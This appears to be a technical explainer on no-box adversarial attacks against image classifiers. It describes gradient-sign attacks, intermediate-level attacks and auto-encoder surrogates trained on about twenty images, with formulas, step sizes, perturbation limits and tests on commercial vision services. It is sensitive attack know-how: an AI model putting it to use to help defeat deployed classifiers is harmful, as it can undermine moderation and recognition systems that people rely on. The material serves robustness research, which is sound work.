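# No-box adversarial attacks with surrogate models trained on a handful of images

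## What a no-box attacker has and lacks

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "washer" or "frog". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier return a wrong label, although a person would still see the same thing in it. In a no-box adversarial attack, the attacker tries to make such pictures without being able to look inside the classifier, test pictures on it, or obtain the pictures it was trained on.

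Since 2020, several research groups have shown that no-box attacks work surprisingly often. Most of them train a small network, the surrogate model, on a few images, called the auxiliary images. They then compute a change that makes the surrogate misclassify a picture, and try the altered picture on the victim model, the classifier they want to fool.

### Computing the alteration

A computer stores a colour picture as a list of numbers, three for each pixel. An attack nudges these numbers up or down. The perturbation limit, written ε (epsilon), is the most that any single number may change. Some papers state it on a scale from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255, so 0.1 on the first scale equals 25.5 on the second.

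Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a simple classifier to explain why such small changes matter. The classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If every value moves up or down by ε, according to the sign of its weight, the total changes by ε × m × n, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. Larger pictures have more values, so the total changes more for the same ε. A picture for Inception-v3, a widely used classifier, has 268,203 values, enough for tiny changes to add up to a large one.

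A neural network has no single list of weights whose signs one could read off, but its gradient does the same job. Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that measures how wrong a network with parameters θ is about picture x with true label y. The gradient of J with respect to x gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which the loss rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) keeps only the signs and moves every value by the full allowance:

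$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

This single step, with ε = 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, made one network misclassify 89.4% of pictures of handwritten digits.

FGSM computes the gradient once and trusts it over the whole distance. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small steps of size α instead and computed the gradient afresh at each. This is the iterated version, I-FGSM:

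$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y)\right)\right\}$$

The clipping function keeps each pixel value within ε of the original and inside the valid range. Kurakin and colleagues changed each value by 1 per step on the 0 to 255 scale and used 20 steps at ε = 16. The iterated version beat the single-step version against Inception-v3 at every ε below 48.

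Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues introduced, repeats the same kind of step but begins at a random point inside the limit. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) gives the starting point, with U a uniform random draw, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) the step:

$$x_0 = x + U(-\epsilon, +\epsilon), \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y)\right)\right)$$

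Π moves a point outside the limit back to the nearest point within it. When the limit applies to each pixel value separately, this is the same as clipping, so the random start is the only real difference from I-FGSM.

The limit deserves more attention than the choice among these formulas. After a first comparison at limits from 2 to 128, Kurakin and colleagues kept the rest of their experiments at or below 16, because people perceive changes of that size as slight noise, if they notice them at all. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020), the first practical no-box study, used limits up to 25.5, where Li and colleagues noticed moiré-like patterns in some of their pictures. Lowering the limit from 25.5 to 20.4 raised the share of attacked pictures that the victims still got right from 31.26% to 43.11%. Papers on this subject use different limits, so their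 results are hard to compare.

### Why the alteration carries over to another model

All three formulas need the gradient of some network, and a no-box attacker has only the surrogate's. The approach can work because a perturbation computed on one model often fools another. Goodfellow and colleagues thought their linear picture also explained this. A perturbation only has to point roughly the same way as the victim's gradient (a positive dot product) and be large enough. Networks that learn the same task also tend to end up with similar weights, so a perturbation that fools one will often fool another.

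They tested the idea by making adversarial examples on a deep network and giving them to two simpler classifiers. When a linear classifier and the deep network both misclassified a picture, the linear classifier chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A far less linear classifier did so 54.3% of the time. These results fit the explanation, though they granted that it does not cover every mistake that carries over. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behave less linearly along the FGSM direction than along a random one, and argues that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear account.

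It is well established that adversarial examples transfer between models, but not why. They transfer to the extent that the surrogate's boundaries between classes match the victim's. This point is central to *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks, and it is the one that matters in practice to an attacker. It is not obvious that the boundaries of a network trained on twenty pictures would match the victim's at all.

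### Levels of access

A white-box attacker holds the victim itself, parameters included, and can compute its exact gradient.

A query-based attacker can only send images to the model and read its output, which may be a bare label, the scores of the few most likely classes, or the scores of all classes. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) showed how to estimate a gradient from scores alone. The attacker changes one pixel value slightly in each direction, compares the two scores, and repeats this for the next value. One complete gradient for Inception-v3 would take 536,406 queries, so *ZOO* updates a few values at a time. Later methods need far fewer queries, and some often succeed in under 100 when they have the scores of all classes.

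A standard transfer attack sends no queries, but it uses a surrogate trained on the victim's full training set or on one of similar size. In research, this usually means downloading one network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and attacking another network trained on the same photographs. Researchers call both transfer and query-based attacks "black-box", but Jalwana and colleagues (2025) consider the label too generous for transfer attacks. They found that these attacks implicitly rely on the victim's training data and the number of classes the victim distinguishes, neither of which an outsider would normally know.

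The no-box attacker has no parameters, no answers and no training data.

### What different authors mean by no-box

The term "no-box" comes from the *ZOO* paper. Chen and colleagues used it for the hardest case they considered, in which the attacker has ordinary labelled pictures but knows nothing about the victim model and may not query it. They did not limit the number of pictures or exclude the victim's own training set. They then turned to query-based attacks, and the no-box setting received little attention until 2020, when Li and colleagues excluded the training set and allowed about twenty labelled pictures.

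Later papers have given the no-box attacker either more or less to work with. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal definition that allows the attacker some samples that the victim very probably classifies correctly. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses neither models nor data. Its attack relies on simple geometric patterns, such as concentric circles, drawn with plotting software, and it describes the 2020 work as no-box only "in a loose sense". *MF-CLIP* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) instead lets the attacker start from CLIP, a public model that links pictures to text. *PGA* (2026) adopts a "practical no-box scenario" in which the attacker has a limited set of unlabeled pictures, much as *Adversarial Pixel Restoration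 as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations* (2022) did.

| Work | Pictures allowed | Labels | Ready-made model | Scale in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A few from the victim's domain, including the one to be attacked | Yes, though two of the three training methods ignore them | No | At most 20 per surrogate in the main tests |
| Sun and colleagues | A few test samples | Yes, with a variant that needs none | No | 1,000 |
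| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | None beyond the picture under attack | No | No | 0 |
| *PGA* | A limited set | No | No | 4,000 or 2,000 |
| Zhang, Qiu and colleagues | Extra pictures from outside the victim's training set | Yes | Yes, CLIP | 400 million picture–text pairs behind CLIP |

The last column ranges from zero to 400 million, so the term "no-box" covers attackers with very different resources. Sun and colleagues argued that banning the attacker from using the victim's training data is meaningless if the attacker may hold as many pictures as the victim's makers did, because the attacker can then train an equivalent surrogate. Their own attack uses only 1,000 pictures, against ImageNet's 1.2 million. Using CLIP goes beyond such a limit, at least in spirit. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues made sure that the pictures they used to adapt CLIP did not overlap with the victims' training sets,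 but CLIP had already learned most of what it knows from its 400 million training pairs. Suya and colleagues note that anyone who uses a public model also indirectly uses whatever data its training set shared with the victim's.

A no-box attacker who has none of the victim's training images may still have similar ones. Li and colleagues and Sun and colleagues drew their auxiliary images from ImageNet's validation set, which comes from the same source as the victims' training images. Suya and colleagues compare distributions rather than individual files, so in their scheme such an attacker's data overlaps completely with the victim's and lacks only quantity. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, write that a no-box attacker knows nothing about the training distribution. Both positions are defensible, but a result obtained with images from the victim's distribution may not hold for an attacker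 who knows nothing about it.

Few people have studied these settings. Of the 164 attacks that Suya and colleagues list, two train a surrogate on a small amount of data, and only one needs neither data nor a ready-made model.

### Measuring success

Victim accuracy is the share of attacked pictures that the victim still classifies correctly, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Attack success rate is the share it gets wrong. The two are not exact complements because victims also misclassify some clean pictures.

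Take 100 pictures, of which the victim gets 80 right before the attack and 20 right after it. Victim accuracy is 20%. An author who counts every wrong answer will report a success rate of 80%, yet the victim had got 20 of the pictures wrong before anyone touched them. What the attack did was remove 60 of the 80 correct answers, which is 75%. This share of originally correct answers removed is the fairest figure for comparing papers, and anyone can work it out from two published numbers:

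$$\text{share removed} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy on attacked pictures}}{\text{accuracy on clean pictures}}$$

The formula slightly underestimates the share of correct answers an attack removes, because an attack sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one by accident. Jeong and colleagues (2026) proposed counting those cases separately in *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency*. If two of the 20 correct answers remaining after the attack were accidents of this kind, the attack removed 62 of the original 80, or 77.5%.

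The victim models' clean accuracy averaged 87.55% in Li and colleagues' study and 66.99% in Sun and colleagues' study. An attack that lowered accuracy to 30% would therefore have removed about 66% of the correct answers in the first study and 55% in the second.

At least one published comparison seems to have made this mistake. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested their patterns only on pictures that all their ordinary victims classify correctly, so in their tests accuracy and success do add up to 100%. They report 98.13% success, against 68.74% for the previous best no-box attack. The second figure is exactly 100 minus 31.26, the victim accuracy under the strongest attack in the main comparison by Li and colleagues. If it was calculated that way, it includes 12.45 points of errors that the victims made without any attack. The older attack removed 64.3% of the victims' correct classifications.

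### Kinds of evidence

Most of the evidence comes from controlled comparisons, in which researchers attack the same victim models with the same images and change only how they train the surrogate. These comparisons can show that one training method beats another. Ablations, which vary the number, labels or source of the auxiliary images, give more direct evidence of how little an attacker needs. Researchers can also compare the results with attacks that use no small surrogate, to check whether training one helped enough to justify the effort. Some groups have also tested their images on commercial services such as Clarifai and Google Cloud Vision. The attack's designers had not analysed these systems beforehand, but outsiders don't know what data the services were trained on, so it is hard to tell from a success why the attack worked.

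## Auto-encoders trained on twenty labelled images

Li and colleagues designed their attack around one picture, say of a washer. The attacker has this picture and up to nineteen others, and knows the label of each. In the main experiments, the surrogate was trained only on twenty pictures from two classes, for example ten washers and ten frogs.

### Why an ordinary classifier fails

Li and colleagues tried the obvious plan of training a classifier to tell washers from frogs and then running I-FGSM on it, using two standard designs, VGG and ResNet. Both over-fitted: they quickly fitted the training pictures but did badly on new pictures of the same two classes. A network with millions of parameters can separate twenty pictures in many ways, and most of them rely on details unrelated to washers or frogs, such as a dark corner or a pink spot.

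Standard remedies helped only a little. Data augmentation randomly alters the training pictures, for instance by flipping or cropping them. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay keeps the parameters small. With these remedies, the VGG networks labelled 68.49% of new pictures correctly on average and the ResNets 63.65%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

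These classifiers were nearly useless as surrogates. The victim models classified 87.55% of the clean images correctly, and still classified 81.29% correctly after an attack computed on the small ResNets. Raising the perturbation limit ε from 0.08 to 0.1 lowered victim accuracy by only 0.35 points. A perturbation in a harmful direction should have done much more damage with a 25% higher limit, so these perturbations probably affected the victims much as plain noise would.

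### Training tasks for an auto-encoder

Li and colleagues therefore replaced the classifier with an auto-encoder, a network whose encoder compresses a picture into a code and whose decoder builds a picture from that code. Earlier work had shown that image-to-image networks can learn a good deal about the internal structure of images even from a single picture.

The network's design comes from *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017). It has six or nine residual blocks, depending on the size of the image, each with two convolutional layers. *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations*, which builds on the same surrogate, describes these blocks as part of the encoder and the decoder as just two layers that enlarge the encoder's output. Most of the network is therefore the encoder, whose output the attack later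 disturbs.

The simplest task is to copy the input. Write Enc(x) for the code of picture x and Dec for the decoder. Training then minimises the squared difference between output and input, added up over all pixel values and all training pictures:

$$L_{\text{plain}} = \sum_i \left\| \mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x_i)) - x_i \right\|^2$$

An auto-encoder trained to reconstruct its input has to represent edges and textures, and it over-fits less than a classifier does. But its loss doesn't depend on which object the image shows, so it can reconstruct washers and frogs well without representing them as different classes.

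To make the content matter, Li and colleagues borrowed two tasks from self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on puzzles made from the images themselves. One is to undo a rotation of 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The other is a jigsaw: cut the picture into four equal tiles, shuffle them, and have the network put the picture back together. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers to name the angle or the arrangement of the tiles, and had found that the networks learned features useful for telling objects apart. Here the network has to draw the restored picture instead of naming the answer. With T for the rotation or the shuffle, and n for the number of pictures, both tasks have the same loss:

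$$L_{\text{rotation/jigsaw}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \left\| \mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(T(x_i))) - x_i \right\|^2$$

The network is trained to output the image x from T(x), a copy that has been either rotated or cut into tiles and shuffled. This altered input is the only difference from plain copying. To recover x, the network has to learn something about how a frog is normally oriented, or which tile belongs at the top left. Neither the rotation task nor the tile task uses the labels.

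The attacker does have labels, though, and prototypical reconstruction puts them to use. Pick one washer and one frog at random from the twenty pictures. These are the prototypes. Now train the auto-encoder so that every washer comes out as the chosen washer and every frog comes out as the chosen frog. Let yᵢ be 0 if picture i shows a washer and 1 if it shows a frog, and let x⁽⁰⁾ and x⁽¹⁾ be the two prototypes. The loss is then:

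$$L_{\text{proto}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \left\| \mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x_i)) - x^{(y_i)} \right\|^2$$

The target for each image is the prototype of its class. Like a classifier, the network can only reach a low loss if it separates the classes. But it outputs a whole image, with a target for every pixel value, instead of a single label.

A network could still succeed by memorising which of the twenty inputs are washers. Li and colleagues made the task harder by using several pairs of prototypes. They attached up to 20 decoders to one encoder, each with its own randomly chosen washer and frog to reproduce, so the same code must contain enough information to reproduce many different targets. Sun and colleagues later described this as training 20 auto-encoders for each category, but the formulas in the original paper have one shared encoder and add only decoders.

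### Reading a prototypical model as a classifier

A prototypical auto-encoder outputs pictures, but one can easily get a label from it. Feed in a new picture, compare the output with the two prototypes, and choose the class of the nearer one. With K decoders, average the distances first:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{y \in \{0,1\}} \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left\| \mathrm{Dec}_k(\mathrm{Enc}(x)) - x_k^{(y)} \right\|$$

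Read this way, the models with several decoders labelled 73.12% of held-out pictures correctly, 4.63 points better than the small VGG networks and 9.47 points better than the ResNets. The gap between their accuracy on training pictures and on new ones was also smaller. Li and colleagues noticed that the training loss was still falling when they stopped, so longer training might have raised held-out accuracy.

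The paper presents the surrogates' accuracies as evidence that prototypical training over-fits less. They do support that, but they are much weaker evidence about why the attacks work. A surrogate with 73% accuracy is not very different from one with 64% or 68%, yet attacks on the prototypical models lowered victim accuracy to 31.26%, compared with 81.29% for the small ResNets. Surrogate accuracy explains the plain auto-encoder's result even less well. That model was not trained to separate the classes, but perturbations computed on it still lowered victim accuracy to 57.78%.

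So accuracy on the two-class task cannot be the main reason a perturbation transfers. Li and colleagues suggest that the plain auto-encoder beats the small classifier because it over-fits less and models patches of the image better. This seems plausible, since victims trained on a thousand classes also have to respond to edges and textures. But the experiments did not measure how closely a surrogate's features match a victim's.

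### The attack, step by step

I-FGSM needs a loss to increase. For a classifier there is an obvious one, the cross-entropy between its scores and the true label. An auto-encoder has no scores, so Li and colleagues made some out of distances between pictures:

$$L_{\text{adversarial}} = -\log p(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad p(y_i \mid x_i) = \frac{\exp\left(-\lambda \left\| \mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x_i)) - \tilde{x}_i \right\|^2\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(-\lambda \left\| \mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x_i)) - \tilde{x}_j \right\|^2\right)}$$

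The picture x̃ᵢ in the numerator is the positive prototype, which the network should output. For a prototypical surrogate, it is the chosen example of the input's class, and for a rotation or jigsaw surrogate, it is the original picture. The denominator also contains negative prototypes, which the attacker draws from the other class. The scaling factor λ was 1 in all experiments.

The two surrogates trained on rotations and jigsaws need no labels during training, but the attack does need them. Its loss uses negative prototypes, so the attacker must know which images belong to the other class.

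Suppose the input is a picture of a washer, and there is one positive prototype (a washer) and one negative prototype (a frog). If a is the squared distance from the network's output to the washer prototype and b is the squared distance to the frog prototype, then with λ = 1 the loss simplifies to log(1 + exp(a − b)).

| Stage of the attack | a (to the washer) | b (to the frog) | p(washer) | Loss |
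|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.953 | 0.049 |
| Part of the way | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| Later | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.119 | 2.127 |

At first the output is close to the washer and the loss is almost zero. As the perturbation grows, the output moves away from the washer and towards the frog, and the loss rises. The loss depends only on the difference a − b. If the attack turned the output into a blur that was 5 units further from both prototypes, a would be 6 and b would be 9, and the loss would stay at 0.049. The attack therefore has to find changes that make the surrogate confuse the two classes. It succeeds if the victim model gives any wrong label, even one other than "frog".

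The attacker runs I-FGSM for 200 steps, changing each pixel value by 1/255 per step. At ε = 0.1 a value can reach its limit after 26 steps, so most of the steps are for correcting which values to raise and which to lower. The method uses the resulting image only to guide a further 100 steps of a different attack, although the attacker could send it to the victim as it is.

### The intermediate level attack

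The intermediate level attack (ILA) starts from a finished adversarial example and looks for one that transfers better. Huang, Katsman and colleagues designed it for ordinary classifiers in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019). They reasoned that an I-FGSM perturbation fits the network used to compute it too closely. Its direction is still useful, because the perturbation transfers much better than random noise. An attacker would like to push further in that direction, but ε limits how much each pixel can change.

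No such cap applies inside the network. Two perturbations that look equally faint can change the output of a middle layer by very different amounts. ILA therefore searches, within the same ε, for a picture that moves the middle layer as far as possible along the direction in which the guide moved it. Let F(x) be the output of the chosen layer, x the original picture, x′ the guide and x″ the new picture. ILA minimises:

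$$L_{\text{ILA}} = -\left(F(x'') - F(x)\right) \cdot \left(F(x') - F(x)\right)$$

The dot denotes a dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Suppose the layer outputs just two values and the guide changes them by (2, 1). The guide itself scores 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. A new picture that changes them by (4, 1) scores 4 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 9. One that changes them by (1, 5) scores only 7, although it changes the output more overall, because much of that change is in another direction. In Huang and colleagues' published version, the search starts again from the original picture, takes the same kind of sign steps as I-FGSM, and clips the result after each step.

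The gain from ILA can be large. One test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with perturbations computed on a ResNet-18 at ε = 0.015. A different network, SENet-18, classified 27.5% of the attacked pictures correctly after 10 steps of I-FGSM and 10 of ILA, compared with 44.4% after 20 steps of I-FGSM alone.

Huang and colleagues found that attacks usually transferred best when they disturbed a late-middle layer. In the early layers, the direction of an I-FGSM perturbation differs more from the direction that fools many networks at once. In the last few layers, the boundary between the classifier's classes is almost or exactly flat, flatter than the boundary that many networks share, so the approximation suits the attacker's own network but not the others.

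Li and colleagues applied ILA to the encoder's output, a natural choice because that is where the network has compressed the picture most. Huang and colleagues' explanation does not fully apply here, though, because the last layer of an auto-encoder gives pixels instead of a classifier's class scores.

The guide may not need 200 steps. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020), by the same three authors as the no-box study, compared guides of different lengths on ordinary classifiers. Running I-FGSM for more steps improved transfer without ILA, but with ILA a guide of 10 steps consistently beat one of 100. If auto-encoders behave the same way, the published 200 steps produce a worse guide than a much shorter run would.

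### Results on ImageNet

For the main test, Li and colleagues chose 5,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, ten from each of 500 classes. They attacked eight models trained on ImageNet: VGG-19, Inception-v3, ResNet-152, DenseNet, SENet, a wide ResNet, PNASNet and MobileNet-v2. Each surrogate was trained on 20 images. The table gives the victims' mean accuracy under attack for each kind of surrogate. The share of correct answers removed is calculated from the clean accuracy of 87.55%.

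| Surrogate | Labels used in training | Victim accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Correct answers removed, ε = 0.1 | Victim accuracy, ε = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | Yes | 81.29% | 7.2% | 81.64% |
| Plain auto-encoder | No | 57.78% | 34.0% | 65.13% |
| Jigsaw | No | 46.04% | 47.4% | 54.41% |
| Rotation | No | 45.35% | 48.2% | 53.43% |
| Prototypical, 1 decoder | Yes | 33.94% | 61.2% | 45.73% |
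| Prototypical, 20 decoders | Yes | 31.26% | 64.3% | 43.11% |

The methods rank in the same order at both limits. Changing from a classifier to a plain auto-encoder lowered victim accuracy by 23.5 points, the largest drop from any single change in the table. Adding a puzzle lowered it by about 12 more points, and replacing the puzzle with prototypes lowered it by roughly another 11.

Some of these differences are more reliable than others. A reviewer of the paper by Li and colleagues complained that the table had no error bars. Repeated training and testing gave standard deviations of about 3 points for the prototypical surrogates, 4 for the two puzzles and 5.5 for the small classifier. The 0.69-point gap between jigsaw and rotation means very little compared with these deviations. Rotation did better against six of the eight victims and jigsaw against two. In *Adversarial Pixel Restoration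 as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations*, a different way of training the same auto-encoders put jigsaw slightly ahead. The gaps between the small classifier, the plain auto-encoder, the puzzles and the prototypes are all much wider and are probably not due to chance.

The attack's success also varied considerably between victims. With 20 decoders, the prototypical surrogates reduced MobileNet-v2's accuracy from 83.88% to 16.34% and PNASNet's from 90.36% to 45.02%, removing about 80% and 50% of their correct answers, respectively. An attacker who cannot query the victim cannot tell which result to expect. Against some victims, the attack worked better than perturbations from a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet, although that comparison used only plain I-FGSM with the ResNet-50.

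Two of the four reviewers asked whether people would notice perturbations of ε = 0.1, and a third pointed out how sharply the attack weakened at 0.08. The attack is much weaker still at ε = 0.03, about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, where the victim models classified 77.54% of the images correctly under the prototypical attack and 84.33% under the small-classifier attack. The prototypical attack is still more effective, but it eliminates only about 11% of the correct answers.

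Li and colleagues also tried limiting the total size of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) instead of the change to each pixel. Victim accuracy was 59.48% with a prototypical surrogate and 81.37% with the small classifier, so the prototypical surrogate has the advantage under both limits.

Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the regions of a picture that contributed most to a classifier's answer, showed how the perturbations affected one victim, VGG-19. The model relied on distinctive parts of the body in clean pictures of animals, but on irrelevant parts of the background in the attacked ones. The auto-encoder's perturbations also looked very different from those computed on the fully trained ResNet-50, rather than like rougher versions of them. The two surrogates seem to expose different weaknesses.

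### Changing the number of decoders and the attack

Li and colleagues varied the number of decoders and kept everything else the same. Mean victim accuracy was 33.94% with one decoder, 32.13% with five, 31.50% with ten and 31.26% with twenty. (The paper's text gives 32.05% for five decoders, but the results for the eight victims average 32.13%.) About two thirds of the 2.68-point improvement came with the first four extra decoders. The total improvement is smaller than the spread between repeated runs, but twenty decoders did better than one against all eight victims, so it is probably real.

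One possible reason the benefit of adding decoders levels off is that, with ten pictures per class, ten decoders can already use every picture as a prototype. Further decoders can only combine the same pictures into new pairs. In a similar test on faces, with only five pictures of each person, the attack used five decoders because there were no more pictures to use as prototypes. Training also converges more slowly with more decoders.

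Changing the attack made about as little difference. Using PGD instead of I-FGSM, with fresh randomness at every step, lowered victim accuracy from 31.26% to 29.82%. The randomness hardly affected the result. Over five runs, the standard deviation was 0.06 points for VGG-19 and 0.16 for ResNet.

Li and colleagues then left out the first attack and gave ILA an unaltered picture from the other class as its guide. In the washer example, ILA would push the washer's code towards that of an ordinary frog. Victim accuracy was 32.47%. They took this as support for running I-FGSM first, arguing that an ordinary picture contains no information about where the surrogate is locally weak. That is fair, but the 200 steps of I-FGSM lowered accuracy by only another 1.21 points, so most of the effect did not depend on them.

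The prototypical surrogate also outperformed the small classifier without ILA, when used with TAP, an older attack that has no guide. Huang and colleagues describe TAP as making the outputs of all layers differ as much as possible from their outputs on the original picture. It lowered victim accuracy to 28.82% with a prototypical surrogate, compared with 77.39% with the small classifier. The 28.82% was lower than the accuracy under any of the combinations with ILA.

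Results varied by less than 4 points across the four ways of attacking a prototypical surrogate (28.82% to 32.47%), but by more than 26 points across the auto-encoder's training tasks (31.26% to 57.78%). Anyone trying to improve this method would therefore do better to work on the training than on the attack.

### What it costs

The twenty training pictures include the one under attack, so the method as described trains a new surrogate for each picture it attacks. A standard transfer attack needs only one surrogate for any number of pictures. Li and colleagues allowed up to 15,000 training iterations, stopping earlier if the loss levelled off, and the attack then takes 300 steps. If a step takes about as much computation as a training iteration, training accounts for up to 98% of the total.

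Sun and colleagues later criticised the method as time-consuming and computationally demanding. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, whose own later attack involves no training, object that the attacker has to collect images and train again for every new image, especially one from a new class. Both groups were presenting less demanding alternatives, but their criticism is correct.

Training a surrogate for a single photograph is practical, since it takes 15,000 iterations of a small network, and all the experiments ran on one graphics card. Training a separate surrogate for each of 5,000 pictures would take 75 million iterations. Attackers could reduce this to 250 surrogates and 3.75 million iterations by using each surrogate to alter all twenty pictures in its training set. This only helps an attacker who wants to alter many pictures of the same few things.

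### What the comparison holds fixed

This experiment is strong because it keeps the data fixed. Every surrogate in the table learned from twenty images, and each kind was tested on the same victims. The auto-encoders also shared one architecture and training schedule. Victim accuracy falls from 57.78% to about 46% when the network has to solve a puzzle. The cause can hardly be extra information about the victim, because there is none, so it must be what the network learned to do with the same few images.

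Moving from puzzles to prototypes changes two things at once. Prototypical training uses the labels, and it also changes the target in the attack loss from the original picture to the prototype of its class. The experiment cannot separate these two effects. It does show that labels alone help little, because the small classifier used the same labels and did worst of all.

The comparison with the small classifier is the least controlled. That surrogate differs from the auto-encoders in architecture, output and task, so the comparison doesn't show which difference made it fail. The test with TAP rules out one explanation, that the classifier's inner layers were fine and I-FGSM did not use them. TAP disturbs the inner layers directly, and the victims still classified 77.39% of the pictures correctly. But TAP disturbs all the layers at once, including the deep ones, where a network trained on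 twenty pictures is least likely to resemble its victim.

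## Attacking only the first layers of a small classifier

TAP failed on the twenty-image classifiers, but the first layers of such a network might still be good enough to attack even if the rest is not. Sun and colleagues built their method on this idea. They trained an ordinary classifier on 1,000 labelled images, ignored its predictions, and computed perturbations only on its first few (shallow) layers, which respond to edges, colours and textures.

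The argument has two premises: that disturbing a network's shallow features can be enough to change its prediction, and that a network learns much the same shallow features from a few images as from a million. If both are true, a perturbation that disturbs the surrogate's shallow features should also disturb the victim's, and the victim's deeper layers will turn the disturbance into a wrong label.

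*Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* (2018) had already proposed that different networks have similar low-level features up to some layer and then diverge, so an attacker should choose the last layer before the divergence. That layer may be very deep in fully trained networks, since *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Inkawhich et al., 2019) concluded that well-trained networks represent even highly abstract content similarly. A surrogate trained on few images should diverge from its victim at a much earlier layer.

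### What a network can learn from one photograph

The evidence for the second premise comes from Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019). *A critical analysis of self-supervision* examines which parts of a network need a large collection of images. They trained AlexNet, an older classifier with five convolutional layers, on as little as a single photograph.

To match the size of ImageNet's training set, they made about 1.28 million variants of the photograph. For each variant they rotated the photograph by up to 35 degrees, cropped it to as little as a thousandth of its area, changed the colours and contrast, and enlarged the result to full size. They then trained the network without labels in three ways. BiGAN learns by generating pictures, RotNet by predicting the angle of a rotation, and DeepCluster by grouping pictures with similar features and predicting the group.

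They graded each layer with a linear probe. They froze the network, trained a simple linear classifier on the layer's output to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and measured its accuracy. The table gives probe accuracy for DeepCluster, a network with random weights, and a network trained with labels.

| Training | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 11.6% | 17.1% | 16.9% | 16.3% | 14.1% |
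| DeepCluster, one photograph | 20.7% | 31.5% | 32.5% | 28.5% | 21.0% |
| DeepCluster, 1.28 million images | 18.0% | 32.5% | 39.2% | 37.2% | 30.6% |
| Labels, 1.28 million images | 19.3% | 36.3% | 44.2% | 48.3% | 50.5% |

Training on one photograph gave a slightly higher score in the first layer than training on a million labelled images, but it fell further behind in each later layer. In the second layer, training on the labelled images raised the score by 19.2 points over random weights, while training on the photograph raised it by 14.4 points, or 75% of that gain. The share dropped to 57% in the third layer, 38% in the fourth and 19% in the fifth.

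The variants were essential. In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, a network trained only on identical copies of one image scored 56.2% in the second layer, barely above the 55.5% for random weights. With all the alterations, it scored 72.3%. Rescaling was the most useful alteration and reached 69.3% by itself, presumably because small pieces of a single photograph have many different textures.

These results support the premise for the first layer and partly for the second. But a probe measures how useful a layer is for classification, while a perturbation needs the surrogate's layer to respond to changes in a picture as the victim's does. Two layers with different filters could get the same probe score. Asano and colleagues also froze the first two layers learned from the photograph and trained the rest of the network on all of ImageNet. It reached 52.5% accuracy, compared with 59.4% for normal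 training and 42.6% with two random layers. They did not attack any network, so whether good features lead to transferable perturbations still had to be tested.

### Steering a picture towards a guide image

An attack on shallow layers can't use the usual loss, because those layers don't output class scores. Sun and colleagues used a method from *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2015). The attacker picks a guide image from another class and changes the original image until the two have similar features inside the network. Inkawhich and colleagues had already used this method to make perturbations transfer between fully trained networks.

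Let φ(x; w) be the shallow features of picture x in a surrogate with parameters w. The original picture is x, the guide is x_g, and d is a measure of distance. The attacker looks for:

$$x^{adv} = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} d\left(\varphi(x_g; w), \varphi(x'; w)\right)$$

*Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes a version of Sabour and colleagues' attack in which d is the squared Euclidean distance and the limit applies to each pixel separately. The attacker can solve the problem with the same small sign steps as in PGD, but taken against the gradient to reduce the distance.

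Suppose the original shows a washer and the guide shows a frog. The attack gives the washer some of the frog's edges and textures, as far as ε allows. The victim's deeper layers then receive features that fit a washer less well, and any wrong answer counts as a success. The surrogate doesn't need to recognise frogs for this to work. The intermediate level attack, by contrast, pushes the features as far as possible in a given direction, with no target features to match.

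### Turning an error in the weights into a change of the picture

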